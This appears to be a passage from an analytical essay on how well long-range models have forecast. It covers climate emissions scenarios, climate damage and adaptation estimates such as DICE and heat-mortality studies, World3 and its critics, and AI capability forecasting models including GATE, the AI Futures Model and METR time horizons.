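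Pielke's *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy* compares the scenario's defenders to a father who projects that his son will grow to nine feet, takes good care of him and then claims credit when the boy stops at 6 feet 2 inches. The analogy is a fair reply to anyone who credits policy with the whole 1.7°C, and to headlines such as King's (2026) *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario – because action is making a difference*. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* gives a more modest account, in which emissions had been following a middle path, renewable energy became cheap faster than expected, and climate policy, "although still limited", played a part. But the analogy doesn't refute the claim of 0.7°C, which starts from the average baseline. To refute that claim, Pielke would have to show that a world without climate policy would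 have warmed by much less than 3.5°C.

Even if the 0.7°C figure is right, only part of it reflects action prompted by the hazard. Hausfather and colleagues expect that clean energy would have become cheaper without the Paris Agreement. They also argue that governments helped make it cheap through American research in the 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s and 2000s, and later Chinese investment. Governments spent this money for various reasons, including energy security and exports. 0.7°C is a reasonable estimate of how far expected warming has fallen, but nobody has worked out how much of that fall came from people heeding climate projections.

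### Climate Action Tracker's estimate

For more than a decade, Climate Action Tracker has repeatedly estimated how much the world would warm by 2100 under the policies governments have at the time. Comparing these estimates does not require modelling a world without climate policy. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025) reports that the estimate fell from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2025, and concludes that the Paris Agreement works.

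A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that much, because technology costs also fell and the method changed. Climate Action Tracker warns that the change in its estimates "cannot solely be attributed to target improvements or real-world action". Nearly all of the decline had happened by 2021. The estimate stayed at 2.7°C through 2024, then dropped to 2.6°C in 2025, largely because of a new way of extending China's emissions to 2100. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) attributes the rise back to 2.7°C in November 2026 mostly to updated data and refined policy projections. Climate Action Tracker considers climate action to have stalled for five years, with rollbacks in some countries, including the United States, Canada and New Zealand, cancelling out progress in others.

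The United Nations Environment Programme's estimates have the same problem. They fell by 0.3°C in 2025, and Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* attributes a third of that to a change in method. Estimates also differ between groups. Skeptical Science's *Exploring newly released estimates of current policy warming* (2025) lists central estimates of warming under existing policies from 2.4 to 2.9°C, and the IEA alone published 2.5°C for one scenario and 2.9°C for another. The 0.5°C spread is not much smaller than the 0.7°C credited to a decade or more of progress.

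A fall of 1°C is still too large to dismiss as a change in method, especially as other groups' estimates have also fallen. It is good evidence that the outlook improved between 2015 and about 2021, but poor evidence of why. Year-to-year changes of 0.1°C are almost no evidence of whether governments did more or less.

### Policies weakened, frozen or strengthened

The CMIP7 scenarios no longer include no-policy baselines. Van Vuuren and colleagues start from the policies of 2025 and ask what happens if governments weaken, freeze or strengthen them. They give several possible reasons for the rollback in the High scenario, including local opposition to wind farms, fear of job losses in fossil fuel industries and a return to nationalism that ends international cooperation on climate. They state that High is not the no-policy reference for the other scenarios.

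The Medium scenario has replaced the baseline as a benchmark. It includes only policies that governments are implementing and leaves out pledges and net-zero targets without policies behind them, so its emissions in 2030 are higher than governments have promised. The modellers assume that each policy stays in place after the period it covers and that governments add nothing new from then on. Technology and policy in other areas may still change. Researchers can measure the effect of a future policy by comparing Medium with a scenario that has stronger policies.

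This is a better starting point for scoring, because Medium's condition is close to the present and anyone can check whether governments have kept to it. But it doesn't measure the same thing as the old baselines. High is 0.4°C warmer than Medium, but that difference isn't the total effect of climate policy so far, because High begins in a world where earlier policies have already helped make solar panels and batteries cheap, and repealing a subsidy doesn't bring back the old price. Hausfather similarly writes that cheap renewables would prevent a rollback from leading to the coal use in RCP8.5. Medium will also need updating. A new version based on 2035 policies would include whatever governments do in the next decade, so comparing it with today's Medium would mix policy changes with changes in data and models, as in Climate Action Tracker's series.

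Two of the seven scenarios include a delayed response. In High-to-Low, governments may change course because of the damage they have seen. In Medium-to-Low, political resistance weakens as damage grows and clean technology gets cheaper. The modellers chose the dates of these changes in advance. They also asked the IAM teams to leave out the effects of warming on farming, energy use and economic growth, because other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate those effects and would otherwise count them twice. So no amount of warming can make governments in these scenarios act sooner. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that they judged the scenarios plausible assuming no climate damage, and that this matters most for the high-emissions ones. A world that warms by 3.3°C with no economic damage or political reaction is an unlikely future, though it is a useful input to a climate model.

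### A model in which policy responds

A few researchers have tried to make policy endogenous, so that it reacts to warming inside the model. The most developed example is the model in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022). Moore and colleagues collected possible feedbacks at a four-day interdisciplinary workshop, checked each against published evidence and kept eight. The table describes the main ones.

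| Feedback | How it works in the model |
|---|---|
| Perception of climate change | Unusually warm weather persuades people that the climate is changing |
| Social conformity | People move towards the opinions and habits of those around them |
| Political interests | A new policy creates industries that defend it, or provokes those it threatens |
| Expressive force of law | A new law signals what society approves of and shifts opinion |
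| Credibility | People who change their own behaviour become more persuasive supporters of policy |
| Falling costs | Using clean technology makes it cheaper |
| Temperature and emissions | Warming changes output and energy use, which on balance slightly lowers emissions |

The model divides people into supporters, neutrals and opponents of climate policy. Each year it calculates a temperature, adds random weather and simulates how people perceive the result. Their opinions then shift, and once supporters outnumber opponents by enough to overcome the political system's bias towards the status quo, policy tightens. Moore and colleagues represent policy as a single carbon price in the rich countries of the OECD, which the rest of the world follows after a delay. The carbon price reduces emissions below a no-policy path that would lead to 3.9°C of warming, and the new emissions determine the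 next year's temperature.

People in the model may judge what is normal from the past eight years, so a hot decade soon seems ordinary. They may also give more weight to weather that fits what they already believe. When both biases are strong, paying more attention to the weather can increase opposition to climate policy, because opponents notice every spell that is cold by recent standards and count it as evidence for their side.

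In the model, learning by doing can reduce emissions sharply, but only if there is enough public support for a first policy that gets construction started. Below that threshold, even a technology with a high learning rate remains expensive because nobody builds it. An unresponsive political system raises the threshold.

#### Fitting the model to data

Many of these effects have no agreed numerical value, so Moore and colleagues used hindcasts to narrow the range. They ran the opinion and policy parts of the model 20,000 times from 2013 and gave more weight to the runs that best matched surveys and carbon prices in nine rich countries up to 2020. In a further 10,000 runs, they compared the modelled effect of carbon prices on emissions with a study's estimate that Sweden's carbon price had cut emissions by 12.5% in 2005. The runs that best matched the survey data tended to have slow movement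 between opinion groups and only a small role for personal experience of the weather.

They then ran the full model 100,000 times from 2020 to 2100, and a clustering method sorted the runs into five groups.

| Group | Share of runs | What happens | Average warming by the 2090s (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48% | Emissions peak in the early 2030s and reach zero by 2080 | 2.3 |
| Aggressive action | 28% | Support spreads fast and emissions reach zero by 2060 | 1.8 |
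| Technical challenges | 18% | Policy tightens as in the modal path, but clean technology disappoints | 3.0 |
| Delayed recognition | 4% | Policy tightens gradually after 2040 | 3.1 |
| Little and late | 2% | Serious policy comes only after 2080 | 3.6 |

None of the groups resembles a world without climate policy. Warming was more than 0.5°C below the no-policy path in 98% of runs and stayed below 2°C in 28%. Public opinion, political responsiveness and the cost of clean technology explained much of the variation. Individual changes in behaviour could tip the whole system under some settings, but those settings were uncommon once the team fitted the model to data.

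#### How far to trust it

The shares are not probabilities in any strong sense. Eight years of opinion data from nine countries are a weak basis for projecting politics in 2070, and the team drew 11 other parameters from wide ranges with little or no data to narrow them. The carbon price data leave out regulations and subsidies. The model also applies a single cost function, based on Sweden's experience, to every country and holds the character of each country's political institutions fixed for 80 years. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite the study among the probabilistic projections whose approach they chose not to follow for CMIP7.

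Moore and colleagues point out that their modal path resembles independent estimates of where current policies and pledges lead, even though they did not put those policies into the model. However, their path has 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2030, above the independent range of 30 to 36 billion. Their 2050 figure of 30 billion is within the independent range of 23 to 40 billion. Events since 2022 also fit the optimistic runs poorly. In the aggressive action group, policy tightens rapidly during the 2020s, but Climate Action Tracker reports five years of standstill.

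The model leaves out the feedback that makes a forecast self-defeating. The people in it react to weather and to one another, not to scientific projections, so decades of warnings affect the results only through the opinions people already held in 2020. To predict how a new IPCC report would change policy, a modeller would need to add a link from published projections to opinion and find data to estimate its strength.

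These faults don't justify going back to assuming that policy won't respond. A conventional baseline sets every political feedback to zero, and Moore and colleagues had evidence that several of them are not zero. Their model is more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for predicting the temperature. For example, the technical challenges group follows almost the same carbon price as the modal path but ends up 0.7°C warmer, so a modeller who forecast policy correctly but got technology wrong would still make a large error in emissions.

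### The response that did not come

Modellers can also assume too much policy response, as they did in SSP1-1.9 and other low scenarios with steep emissions cuts from 2020. Emissions kept rising after the pandemic, and Van Vuuren and colleagues found many of the old low pathways inconsistent with this decade's trends. The replacement for SSP1-1.9 includes an extra 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about five years of emissions at today's rate.

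IAM teams built SSP1-1.9 by working backwards from a temperature limit to find emissions that would meet it. The scenario therefore described what governments would have to do and, like RCP8.5, was not a forecast. Critics had questioned the plausibility of both extremes, but anyone who planned on the low pathway would have underestimated the warming to prepare for, which can be more dangerous than overestimating it. Van Vuuren told E&E News' *The worst case climate scenario is gone* that warming peaks at about 1.7 or 1.8°C and then falls in the best pathway he and his colleagues could now think of.

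Part of the error came from slow updating, since climate modellers were still running the old scenarios in 2020, when the cuts were supposed to begin. The CMIP7 scenarios match observed emissions in 2023, stay close to current trends until 2025 and diverge only from 2026. This makes the starting point realistic, but governments may still not act afterwards. The Very Low scenario assumes that governments make progress on existing promises by 2030, including a global pledge to cut methane, and then speed up, but Climate Action Tracker reports that methane emissions rose by 3.5% between 2020 and 2023.

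Government promises would be a poor substitute for a forecast of policy. Climate Action Tracker projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies, 2.1°C if governments meet their binding targets and 1.9°C if they also meet every other target they have announced. The 0.8°C difference between the first and last figures depends on action that governments have promised but not yet taken. Delay also makes the promised action harder to deliver. Emissions would have to fall by about 4% a year until 2030, 7% a year in the early 2030s and 9% a year from 2035 to 2050 to keep warming as little above 1.5°C as is still possible.

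## Damage and adaptation: from a warmer climate to economic loss

Long-range models have often left out adaptation as well as policy response. Farmers may plant other crops, for example, and households may buy air conditioners. Critics first made this objection forcefully against *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two co-authors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, business people and officials, sponsored the work. The book sold some 10 million copies.

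### World3 and its critics

The book's projections came from World3, a computer model with about 150 equations, which Hayes (2012), in *Computation and the Human Predicament*, translated line by line into a modern programming language. It has five sectors: population, farming, industry, non-renewable resources and pollution. Twelve of the equations track stocks, such as the number of people in an age group. Each stock rises by its inflow and falls by its outflow:

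stock now = stock before + time step × (inflow − outflow)

Population and industrial capital tend to grow exponentially, because a larger population has more children and more factories can build more factories. The stock of resources can only fall, at a rate that depends on population and consumption per person. Industrial pollution harms farming and shortens lives.

In the standard run, which covers 1900 to 2100, growth continues throughout the twentieth century. Resources then run short, and industry, food and population collapse before the middle of the twenty-first century. With twice the initial stock of resources, industry grows larger, pollution runs out of control, and the collapse is worse.

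In an interview in Oltmans (1974), *On Growth*, William Nordhaus objected that nobody in such models reacts to scarcity. He said that when resources run out, prices don't rise, firms don't recycle, no government steps in, and people behave like "dumb lemmings". He was speaking mainly about *World Dynamics*, a book on World3's simpler predecessor. He also objected that population in the model grew faster as people became richer, when almost every study had found the opposite.

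Researchers at the University of Sussex made a similar case in 1973. They complained that the model lacked "adaptive economic technological and social feedback processes", as quoted in MacNeil (2025), *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, a history critical of the Sussex group. The researchers found that adding continuous technical progress to every part of the model postponed the collapse indefinitely.

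The MIT team replied that World3 already included some technology, such as health care, birth control and better farming. Users could also switch on recycling or pollution control from a chosen date. The team refused to make technological progress automatic because they thought new technology depended on social choices and arrived late. They added that a model with exponentially improving technology will produce exponential growth.

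Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, showed how much depends on this one assumption. He used a simple growth model in which labour accounts for 0.6 of output, capital for 0.2, and land and natural resources for 0.1 each. Output per person then grows at the rate

g = (h − 0.2n − 0.1m) / 0.8

where h is the rate of technical progress, n is population growth and m is the share of the remaining resources that people use each year. Nordhaus set n at 1% and m at 0.5%, which together create a drag of 0.25 percentage points. With no technical progress, output per person falls by about 0.3% a year, and people are 27% poorer after a century. With progress of 1% a year, the low end of the historical range in rich countries, they are about two and a half times richer.

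But this formula assumes that people can always replace land and resources with labour and capital. Nordhaus conceded that if some input is truly essential, even a perfect price system cannot prevent decline, because signalling scarcity through prices does not remove it. In his climate example, if a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide would be catastrophic and nobody could reduce the carbon released per unit of output, world output could never rise more than about a quarter above its 1992 level. He did not think anyone had shown these conditions to be realistic, but he accepted that only evidence could settle the question.

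The evidence since then is mostly unfavourable to World3. According to Hayes, Graham Turner reported that its projections closely matched data for 1970–2000. However, the standard run grows throughout those decades, so the match doesn't test the collapse. A 1992 update, *Beyond the Limits*, had earlier turning points. In its basic scenario, food production per person peaked in 1994 and then fell by 40% over three decades, while industrial output per person peaked around 2010 and then fell by about 4% a year. In reality, both are now higher than they were at those dates.

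The MIT team had described their graphs as tendencies, not exact predictions, and the basic scenario assumed no major change in policy. The world did not adopt the limits on growth that the team recommended, so that assumption roughly held, and it is fair to count the timing as wrong. The data show that leaving out much of people's response made the projections too pessimistic for at least thirty years, though they cannot rule out a later collapse.

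### What a damage function contains

DICE lets technology improve but still has to represent the harm from warming. In the version by Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, the share of world output lost to warming is

Ω = ψ₁T + ψ₂T²

where T is warming since 1765 in degrees Celsius, ψ₁ is 0 and ψ₂ is 0.003467. At 3°C the loss is 0.003467 × 9, or 3.12% of output. Because damage rises with the square of temperature, the step from 3 to 4°C costs more than twice as much as the step from 1 to 2°C.

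The 3.12% has three components. A summary of published damage studies accounts for 1.62%. A study of tipping points (thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes irreversibly) adds 1%. The last 0.5% is an allowance, based on judgement, for everything left out. Most of the published studies omit effects such as biodiversity loss, extreme weather and social unrest.

The function also assumes that the share of output lost depends only on global temperature, not on how quickly the world warmed or how long it has been warm. A world four times richer therefore loses four times as much money at the same temperature, even if its people live in better buildings.

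### Pindyck's objection

The economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2013 that modellers had neither a theory nor data from which to derive such a curve. As Rising, Taylor and colleagues (2022) summarise his point in *Challenges and innovations in the economic evaluation of the risks of climate change*, modellers often choose the parameters so that damage over a narrow range, such as 1 to 3°C, agrees with what people already expect. The resulting function reflects expert opinion, although it looks like a measurement. Rising and colleagues add that the damage estimates in cost-benefit IAMs still tended to be based, directly or indirectly, on studies from the 1990s.

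Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reply that richer data, faster computing and closer links with natural science have since weakened Pindyck's objection. Only the richer data really address it, because faster computing cannot show how much economic damage a degree of warming causes. The data have improved. For example, *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* estimated damage region by region in four sectors and used the results to calculate the social cost of carbon, the total future damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. At a 3% discount rate, the cost was $59 with the older damage function from DICE-2016 and $80 with the four sectoral functions.

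The researchers also tried two global damage functions based on statistical summaries of the literature, which changed the preferred estimate by between −18% and +11%. This is reassuring, but damage functions that draw on overlapping research can share its omissions.

Estimates differ much more when researchers work from the top down. Bottom-up estimates add up separate losses, such as damaged crops and flooded buildings, while top-down estimates use a statistical link between temperature and the output of a whole economy. *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty* used DICE-2016 for the low end of the published range and a top-down study by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel for the high end. In the high-end estimate, warming slows economic growth instead of only reducing output in the year it occurs.

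This distinction matters a lot over a century. If a hot year lowers output by 0.2% and the economy then recovers fully, output after eighty such years is only 0.2% below its normal path. If each hot year instead lowers growth by 0.2 percentage points and the loss is never made up, output is about 15% lower after eighty years. A few decades of noisy data are often not enough to tell which description is right.

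### Weitzman's objection

Martin Weitzman's concern was with extreme warming, where DICE's curve seemed to him implausibly mild. In 2012 he proposed adding a term with a very high exponent:

loss = 1 − 1 / [1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754]

Cai notes that this makes the loss 50% of output at 6°C. The table compares the formula with DICE-2023.

| Warming (°C) | Loss in DICE-2023 | Loss in Weitzman's function |
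|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 4.5 | 7.0% | 15% |
| 6 | 12.5% | 50% |

The two functions almost agree at 3°C, so they could not be distinguished using any amount of data on milder warming, but at 6°C one gives a loss four times as large as the other. Weitzman's 50% figure was also a judgement. He argues that modellers should not assume an extreme outcome is mild when nobody knows how bad it would be.

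Unlikely outcomes can then account for much of the expected loss. Suppose there is a 95% chance of 3°C and a 5% chance of 6°C. The expected loss is 3.6% of output with the DICE function and 5.3% with Weitzman's, and nearly half of the 5.3% comes from the 6°C case. A risk-averse planner would give that case even more weight.

Modellers have responded partly by adding tipping points, and their results depend heavily on how they treat the risk. Barrage and Nordhaus included tipping points as a fixed loss of 1% of output at 3°C of warming. Other versions of DICE treat tipping as random, so the planner will pay to make it less likely. Cai reports that one such model, with five tipping points that can trigger one another, raised the initial social cost of carbon nearly eightfold.

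In the working paper of the same title, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) put a "warning label" on their damage curve and say it is not well suited to warming above 4°C. This limit matters less now that the highest emissions scenarios have been retired, but the range for the new High scenario still extends above 4°C, so the disagreement matters for anyone planning for the upper end of that range.

### How adaptation enters a model

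A model can leave adaptation out, as the 1980 study of sea-level rise did. In DICE, adaptation is implicit in the coefficient ψ₂, which combines damage studies that allow farmers or city planners to adjust with studies that do not. A user cannot tell how much adaptation is reflected in the 3.12% or change the amount.

Adaptation can also be a choice with a cost. In 2009 Kelly de Bruin, Rob Dellink and Richard Tol published AD-DICE, a version of DICE in which the planner decides how much protection to buy as well as how far to cut emissions. The total loss is

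total loss = D × (1 − p) + cost of protection

where D is the damage without protection and p is the share that protection prevents. Suppose D is 6% of output and preventing a share p costs 5p² per cent of output. The planner buys protection until a little more would cost as much as it saved, which happens when p is 0.6. The remaining damage is then 2.4% and protection costs 1.8%, for a total of 4.2%. A model without adaptation would report 6%, which is too high. A model that counted the benefit of protection but not the bill would report 2.4%, which is too low.

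The planner in such a model has perfect information and can always afford the best level of protection. Real households may not know the risk or may have no savings, so modelling adaptation as a choice with a cost can overstate it, whereas World3 understated it. The only way to find out how much people adapt is to measure what they have done.

### Measured adaptation: heat deaths and crops

The damage from a warmer climate is hard to measure because people adapt differently to a lasting change in climate than to a brief change in weather. A researcher can compare a town's death rate in hot and mild years, but people cannot rebuild their houses for one hot summer, so the comparison misses slow adaptation. A comparison between hot and cool places captures slow adaptation, but the places also differ in wealth, diet and medical care.

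Carleton and colleagues (2022), in *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*, combined the two approaches. They collected death records for regions within 40 countries and estimated how deaths in each region changed with the weather from year to year. They let the effect of a hot day vary with the region's income and usual climate, and found that extreme heat killed fewer people in places that were richer or more used to it. The table gives their projections for 2100 under RCP8.5.

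| What the projection includes | Extra deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| No income growth or adaptation | 221 |
| Income growth and adaptation | 73 |
| The same, plus the cost of adapting | 85 |

The last row expresses the cost of adapting as an equivalent number of deaths. The team had no records of what people spent on cooling or better buildings, so they inferred the cost from behaviour. If people in a mild region do not take the precautions that people in a hot region take, those precautions presumably cost more than they would be worth in the mild region.

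Ignoring income growth and adaptation would therefore have overstated the harm by a factor of 2.6. The team still valued the remaining harm at about 3.2% of world output in 2100, almost half of DICE-2023's estimate of all damage at 4.5°C, which is roughly the warming in RCP8.5.

The result relies on extrapolation, because many of the poorest and hottest countries had no usable death records. It also assumes that a region that becomes richer and hotter will resemble places that are rich and hot today. More of the fall in deaths came from higher incomes than from getting used to heat, so the result is sensitive to the income projections, which have been a weak part of the baselines.

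Adaptation helped much less with crops. *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren et al., 2025) used records of six staple crops from 12,658 regions, covering two-thirds of the world's crop calories. Like the study of deaths, it estimated how the effect of weather varied with local income and climate, in this case for crop yields. Each degree of global warming reduced production by about 120 calories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. In its projections, adaptation and rising incomes offset 23% of the losses in 2050 and 34% at the end of the century with high emissions, but only 6% and 12% with moderate emissions.

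The largest crop losses were in today's breadbaskets, including rich ones, where a favourable climate has given farmers little reason to prepare for heat. Wealth protected harvests from heat less reliably than it protected people. The estimate reflects how farmers behave now, so it leaves out crop varieties not yet bred and new farmland in places that are now too cold.

Together the studies support part of the complaint against World3, since leaving out adaptation can exaggerate harm several times over. But they do not show that adaptation removes most harm of every kind. Income growth and adaptation prevented two-thirds of the projected heat deaths but at most about a third of the crop losses, so a modeller cannot use the figure for one kind of harm to estimate adaptation to another, least of all to AI.

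### A withdrawn estimate

One prominent case showed that top-down estimates can depend on very little data. *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024) used forty years of records from more than 1,600 regions to project that warming would leave world income 19% lower by mid-century than it would otherwise have been (likely range 11 to 29%), almost regardless of emissions in the meantime. A network of central banks and financial supervisors built the results into the climate scenarios it provides to banks.

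In August 2025 Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang reported that much of the result came from Uzbekistan, whose economic data for the 1990s contained implausible swings. When they left it out, the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. Another critic, Christof Schötz, pointed out that neighbouring regions tend to have the same weather, booms and slumps, so treating them as independent had made the estimate look more certain than it was.

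Kotz and his colleagues corrected the Uzbek data, changed how they controlled for economic trends and allowed for links between neighbouring regions. Their estimate of the loss by mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, but the range widened to between 6% and 31%. They judged the changes too large for a correction and withdrew the paper in December 2025.

The small change in the central figure is weaker support than it seems, because the method changed as well as the data. The criticism also does not show that the true loss is small, since 23% of world income would still be far above any loss in DICE for this century. But a result that depends so heavily on one country, with well under 1% of the world's people, is a poor basis for stress-testing banks. Critics found the fault because the data and code were public, not because anyone had compared the projection with what happened to the economy.

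### Scenarios without damage

Van Vuuren and colleagues leave climate damage out of the economies in the CMIP7 scenarios both to avoid counting it twice and because IAMs cover only some kinds of damage and lack the detail to represent many local systems and ways of adapting. Including damage would therefore give a partial and somewhat arbitrary result. They encourage IAM teams to produce additional scenarios that include it.

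If the DICE function is roughly right, the omission has little effect on emissions. At the High scenario's 3.3°C, the function gives a loss of 3.8% of output, and emissions would fall by about the same percentage if nothing else changed. That drop is far smaller than the gaps between the scenarios. The omission matters much more if warming slows growth year after year, as Burke, Hsiang and Miguel estimated.

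It can also distort estimates of adaptation. Warming does not reduce incomes in the High scenario, so a researcher who uses them to project how many households will own air conditioners will overstate adaptation and understate damage. The error will be largest in hot, poor countries, where both the expected damage and the benefit of higher incomes are greatest.

### Why damage estimates have no track record

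Economic damage from warming cannot be measured directly, as temperature can, because it is the difference between the actual economy and the economy in a world that did not warm, which cannot be observed. The damage should also still be small. In DICE-2023, warming of 1.5°C, close to today's level, reduces output by 0.8%, or about three months of ordinary growth. The pandemic reduced world output by about 3% in 2020. Nobody could tell from data on world output whether the true loss today is half or twice the DICE figure.

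The most important part of the damage curve covers temperatures that no modern economy has experienced, and no law comparable to the conservation of energy ties a country's income to its temperature. Adaptation makes the curve even harder to estimate, because the relationship between heat and harm changes as people respond to the heat.

The damage coefficient in DICE almost doubled between the 2016 and 2023 versions. New studies, the tipping-point estimate and a larger allowance for omissions caused the change, not an observed failure of the old function. Damage functions from the 1980s can't be tested in the way that climate modellers can test a projection from 1988 against the thermometer record.

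Researchers can test some of the parts. They could fit a model of heat deaths to records up to 2010 and check whether it predicts the deaths in later heatwaves, or do the same with harvests. Such a test would show whether people are adapting as fast as the model assumes. It would still provide little evidence about the damage from 3°C of warming, or about losses such as extinctions, whose size depends on how much people value the species.

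## AI capability models: technical progress that feeds on itself

It will be decades before anyone can test an estimate of the damage from 3°C of warming. Models of AI progress predict the next few months and years, so forecasters can already score some of these predictions, although the record is less than two years long. Most IAM teams ran their models without technical progress that responds to prices or use. Such progress is central to AI capability models because better AI helps people build better AI.

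Two models differ in how they represent AI speeding up its own progress. GATE, from the research group Epoch AI, simulates the whole economy, and in it AI speeds up its own progress mainly by making the world richer. The AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, simulates a leading AI company whose AI systems do more and more of its research.

### GATE: from computing power to economic growth

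Epoch AI presents *GATE* (2025), short for the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, as an integrated assessment model. As in DICE, a planner divides output between consumption and investment.

**Compute.** The central quantity is effective compute, which is the amount of calculation available, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm lets a company train an equally good AI system with half the calculations, effective compute doubles even though nobody has bought a chip. Studies cited by Epoch AI found that the calculation needed for a given benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months. The planner can buy more chips, pay for research into better chips, or pay for research into better software. Software research has an advantage because it improves every chip already in use. Software efficiency S grows at the rate

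growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

where R is research spending, λ sets how strongly progress responds to it, and θ is a constant. When φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Hardware efficiency follows an equation of the same form.

Several factors slow this growth. Growth slows as efficiency approaches a ceiling that the user chooses. Chips lose about 30% of their value each year. Expanding quickly costs disproportionately more, partly because a chip factory takes about two years to build. Waste heat also limits total computing.

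**Automation.** GATE treats work as a long list of tasks and assumes that AI trained with more effective compute can do more of them. For example, if AI can already do 10% of tasks, and that share starts to rise when a training run reaches 10^31 operations and hits 100% at 10^36, each tenfold increase in between adds 18 percentage points. The amount of compute needed to automate every task matters most of these figures, but nobody knows it, so the user has to choose it.

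Tasks in GATE complement one another, so a shortage of one limits how much the others can contribute. The table shows the economy's combined labour input, starting from 1, when AI supplies unlimited labour for the tasks it can do. It uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so one task is a poor replacement for another.

| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks | Displaced workers stop working |
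|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 |

Output rises by less than this because it also needs buildings, machines and land. Automating the first half of all tasks has a modest effect, and most of the growth still comes when people have few tasks left. A mild economic effect today is therefore weak evidence against a large one later.

In GATE, investment responds to the return from automation. Higher output pays for more chips and research, which automate more tasks and raise output again. By default the planner has perfect foresight, as investors do in many IAMs. One optional setting makes the planner uncertain about how much compute automation needs, and another makes it undervalue research. The planner's objective counts only household consumption, so an accident or public alarm would not reduce investment unless it also reduced consumption. GATE therefore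 lacks the damage and response links that DICE has, although it is called an IAM.

Epoch AI built GATE for exploring assumptions and lets users change nearly all of them, so there is no single GATE forecast to score.

### The AI Futures Model: a loop inside one company

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. That December, the group replaced the scenario's forecasting model with the one in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

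The AI Futures Model also starts with effective compute, which determines how capable the company's AI is. More capable AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, which gives the company more coding labour and lets it set up experiments faster. Progress then depends on "research taste", the modellers' term for skill in choosing which experiments to run. AI's research taste also improves with effective compute. Running more and better-chosen experiments makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute and starts the loop again.

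The main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI so capable that the company would do better with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

Other factors can slow this feedback loop. Faster coding does not supply more chips for experiments, and growth in chips and staff may slow. In August 2026 the modellers added a delay, because a better algorithm barely improves the company's AI until the company trains a new system with it. The delay made the fastest scenarios less likely.

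To predict dates from this loop, the modellers have to estimate how close current AI is to automating coding. Nobody can observe that directly, so they infer it from something measurable.

### Time horizons

Their first choice was the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define it as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks several times, fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Forecasters also use a stricter version that requires an 80% chance of success.

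The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and the AI usually finishes much faster. A two-hour horizon does not mean that AI can replace two hours of an experienced employee's day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people timed are new to the task, like a freelancer or a new hire. The tasks are also self-contained and mostly have clear success criteria, and AI does worse on messier work.

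In the original trend, based on AI systems from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Extending the seven-month trend from one hour would have given about 7 hours by November 2026. *AI 2027* had pointed to a faster recent trend, with a doubling every 3.5 months, which would have given about 52 hours. The result was between the two, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

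Shorter-range forecasts have been hard to judge even a few months later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in March that her January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 looked much too low, because METR had already put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. But the old test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure is close to her January forecast.

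The rate of growth is more certain than the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, including errors from failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, that would shift the date when AI reaches any given horizon by about four months. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in horizons was therefore less impressive than it looked.

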